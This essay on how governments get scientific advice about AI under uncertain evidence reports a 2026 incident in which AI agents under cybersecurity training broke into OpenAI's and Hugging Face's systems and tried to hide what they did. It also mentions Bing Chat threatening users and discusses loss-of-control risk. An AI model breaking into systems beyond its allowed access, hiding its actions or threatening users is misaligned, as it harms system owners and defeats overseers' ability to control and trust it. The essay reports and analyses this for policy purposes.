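An estimate given as a range, with its date and assumptions, can still mislead a minister if the evidence behind it is a year old. Advisers on AI face an evidence dilemma, because firm evidence may arrive after the decision, but advising sooner may mean offering a guess. According to *AI explained*, a guide from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, there are already more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, but people rarely test whether they work. So acting early hasn't yet produced much evidence about what works.

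### Too early and too late

American health advisers moved too early in 1976. A new swine flu virus had infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and officials who feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic persuaded President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped the programme that December. The pandemic never came, and a few hundred of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised the officials for committing to mass vaccination before they had to, when the government could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited for further outbreaks before injecting anyone.

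Advice can also come too late, and that mistake is harder to see while it is happening. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence isn't neutral, because the available evidence is a skewed sample of what people could know. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in February 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also find some harms easier to measure than others. They can quickly spot open prejudice in a model's answers, but the same tests may miss subtler bias. And a good safety record can't rule out a new kind of disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986.

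A minister who refuses to act without evidence will therefore neglect some dangers only because nobody measured or disclosed them. Casper and colleagues add that industries have exploited this reluctance to act. They quote three statements urging restraint, from a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter about AI by members of Congress, and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements are uncomfortably similar, but that doesn't show that the letter about AI was wrong. People who ask for more evidence are sometimes right, as they would have been about swine flu.

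Casper and colleagues quote their opponents. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimates of the probability of an AI disaster meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them, and they don't want governments to act on them. The investor Martin Casado would keep existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risks of AI. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position in 2024, arguing that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence behind them. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article didn't disclose, including Fei-Fei Li, who had co-founded a company. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer the argument that such policies need strong evidence.

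The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They list 15 such goals and find that the EU and all six countries they examined, including Britain and the United States, could adopt more of them. Bommasani and Li later helped write California's report, which recommended several of the same rules. Neustadt and Fineberg would probably have approved of this approach, since it lets a government collect reports now and decide about licences later.

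The remaining disagreement is about expensive measures, such as licensing or a pause, and it depends on whether small accidents will come before a large one. Reporting rules give policymakers time to act if small accidents come first, but the reports will arrive too late if a system can hide a dangerous ability until nobody can stop it.

### Sixteen months or two

The table compares how long five pieces of advice took. The last column helps show how much each delay would matter today. It uses the METR measurements that Angela McLean's office cited, in which the length of the software tasks that models can complete rose 180-fold in 23 months. If the pace was steady, the length doubled roughly every three months.

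| Advice | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay | Growth in task length over such a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First UK scenarios | Writing, autumn 2023 | Publication, April 2025 | About 18 months | About 60 times |
| OPECST's report on AI | Request, July 2023 | Publication, November 2024 | 16 months | About 40 times |
| California's report | Request, September 2024 | Final version, June 2025 | 9 months | About 8 times |
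| Lords Library briefing | MI5 chief's speech, October 2025 | Debate, January 2026 | Under 3 months | About 2 times |
| UN panel's brief on the breach | OpenAI's confirmation, July 2026 | Publication, September 2026 | 2 months | About 1.6 times |

These delays cover different stages of the process. OPECST's rapporteurs spent their 16 months interviewing and writing, whereas McLean's office wrote its scenarios quickly and the government then took more than a year to publish them. Faster research would not have shortened the government's delay. The California group cut its effective delay to six months by publishing a draft in March, which legislators could read while still working on SB 53. The Lords Library was quick partly because its researchers summarised evidence that others had already gathered.

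Despite long preparation, OPECST's rapporteurs relied on that month's press reports of a slowdown. Members didn't publicly revisit that assessment until their hearing in April 2026. The first British scenarios stayed on the government's website for 14 months before a new set replaced them. On a subject like AI, correcting advice quickly probably matters as much as publishing it quickly.

### The breach of Hugging Face

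Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating for cybersecurity broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without a human directing the individual steps. The event tested how quickly every advisory channel responded to new evidence.

OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to the timeline in *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a charity that campaigns on this risk. The UN panel's brief, the first scientific assessment for governments, appeared two months after OpenAI's confirmation. Around half the time between the start of the agents' activity and the brief passed before the public knew anything. Quicker advisers could shorten only the second half, because they could not start until they knew about the activity. Shortening the first half would take a rule that makes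 companies report such incidents.

Legislators responded first. Dame Chi Onwurah of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the breach with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in the 4 September letter that also questioned Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic. She asked what the breach meant for Britain's safety framework, what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate, how confident the government was in companies' testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She wanted answers by 18 September.

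American senators questioned OpenAI directly. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called it reckless to continue testing after staff detected the behaviour. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Democrats also sent questions. Asking questions is a good response to thin evidence because questions can't overstate a risk. But senators who get their answers directly from OpenAI still need somebody independent to check them.

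### What the UN panel wrote

The panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. It drew on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by METR. The evidence from the summer supported a limited finding that agents in a real system had pursued goals that conflicted with people's intentions and had tried to hide some of what they did. The panel separately examined how the same mechanisms could cause more serious trouble in more capable agents.

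The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control, according to the page introducing its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel also wrote that stopping the agents discussed in the brief doesn't demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable ones. Policymakers therefore can't cite the brief as a forecast of takeover or as proof that the safeguards worked.

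The brief also covered the disagreement over loss of control, which the panel's July report had wrongly left out. Tucker and colleagues quote the panel as writing that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. The panel still didn't report how many experts hold each view.

Tucker and colleagues published their criticism 15 days later. One of them, Virginia Dignum, directs an AI policy lab at Umeå University in Sweden. They argued that by making this breach its first case study and treating it as a problem of AI agents, the panel had already decided that it was something new, when it might have been an ordinary failure of security and oversight. They also argued that governments can hold companies liable for misconduct without settling a contested question about catastrophe.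 Liability would help governments get around the evidence dilemma if it worked well here, but the panel had doubts because it is difficult to prove causation, define reasonable care, and cover losses too large for one company.

The complaint about the panel's wording has more to do with speed. The panel explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and didn't imply a human-like mind. It then wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group, which sounds like a motive. The panel had released the text as an "advance unedited version", and an editor with two more weeks might have caught the sentence. The panel promised to post updated versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones, so readers can check whether the sentence changes.

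The panel's brief made no recommendations, but the UN's own news service presented it as a demand in *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a story carried by Global Issues. The headline had some basis, because a panel member, Qinghua Lu, had said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards".

### Chief advisers, committees and labs

British ministers were slower to discuss the breach in writing. Two days after the UN brief, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He didn't mention the breach in the letter, but Byrne had asked about regulation in general, and Narayan enclosed a newspaper article setting out his approach.

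McLean could have briefed the prime minister on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and may have done so. Public advice that autumn from the Council for Science and Technology, which the chief scientific adviser co-chairs, addressed a different concern. Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, reports a warning that without urgent action Britain risked becoming merely a high-value customer for other countries' AI. OPECST had also been preoccupied with sovereignty two years earlier.

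Byrne's committee did much of the work for MPs. On 13 October its members heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Officials and the AI Security Institute appeared last. Because MPs heard the critics first, they could test the companies' answers on the same day, which OPECST's members hadn't done with Arthur Grimonpont's claims.

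The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed five weeks later. In it, Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any legal power to inspect models or halt their release. They noted that the AI Security Institute isn't a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. The summary states that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks", without mentioning that experts disagree about the worst of those risks.

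Eleven days later the government's own specialists made a similar claim much more cautiously. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter from the institute's directors, is dated the next day. The directors were mainly concerned with AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. On Monday Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the sentence with this qualification included.

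The hedge was weaker in the Prime Minister's Office's written statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It quotes Burnham as saying, without any uncertainty, that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point", although officials wrote elsewhere on the page that it only "looks like" this could be happening. At Burnham's request, the institute published its letter that afternoon, so anyone could compare it with the statement. Private advice from a chief scientific adviser is seldom published like this. The institute could act this quickly because it tests models all year.

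University labs also responded quickly, but informally. Stanford HAI's scholars discussed the breach at a public event in September, and Dignum and her colleagues wrote an article. Neither the event nor the article needed peer review, and neither was as thorough as Luca Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk, which took a specialist at a lab months to produce.

### Advice built for speed

Governments have designed several procedures for getting scientific advice in weeks. They save time by cutting different parts of the review process.

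In Australia, academics write rapid response reports to answer a few specific questions from the government. In early 2023 Ed Husic, the science minister, asked about the opportunities and risks of generative AI and what other countries were doing about it. Researchers working through the Australian Council of Learned Academies finished their report by 24 March, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Academies often take a year or more over a full study, with several rounds of comment. A rapid report relies on a small team and a few reviewers, so it describes the evidence at one point in time and reflects which experts the organisers could reach that month. Publishing this report took longer than writing it, and the public didn't see it until June.

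In Britain, SAGE, the emergency group that the chief scientific adviser convenes, can work within days. It first met about Covid on 22 January 2020, two days before ministers' first COBR meeting on it. Its scientists often judged findings that no journal had reviewed yet, so they reviewed one another's work at the meetings. Outsiders could do little to help, because the government didn't publish a list of participants until May. That month the former chief adviser David King set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which met in public. Experts worried about AI would find it harder to do the same if the evidence were secret.

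SAGE could be prepared before an AI emergency begins. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told parliament that the technology department's AI risk register already included loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Advisers who write scenarios before a crisis have time to get them reviewed, and during the crisis they need to check only what has changed.

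Bengio's team adopted interim updates because a yearly report was too slow. It published two, in October and November 2025, between the first and second editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The updates reach legislators quickly, as the October one did through the Lords Library's January briefing. But each covers fewer subjects than a full edition and gives outsiders much less time to check and comment on it, and readers may still give it as much weight as the full report.

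The EU's procedure omits the most review and requires the least proof. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. The panel needs only reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for models with systemic risk. It must set out the facts and its reasons, but Article 90 doesn't require it to establish how likely the harm is, consult other scientists, publish anything or record how many of its members disagreed.

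Such thin review is less alarming because an alert can't ban a model by itself. It only allows the Commission to start using its powers, for example to demand documents from the company or to evaluate the model, and further action would need evidence from that investigation. This is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend, and it avoids the mistake of 1976 because officials can decide quickly whether to investigate and decide later whether to do more. The procedure might still have missed the summer's breach, because those agents were under evaluation inside an American company and lawyers could argue about whether the Act covers a model that its developer hasn't released in Europe.
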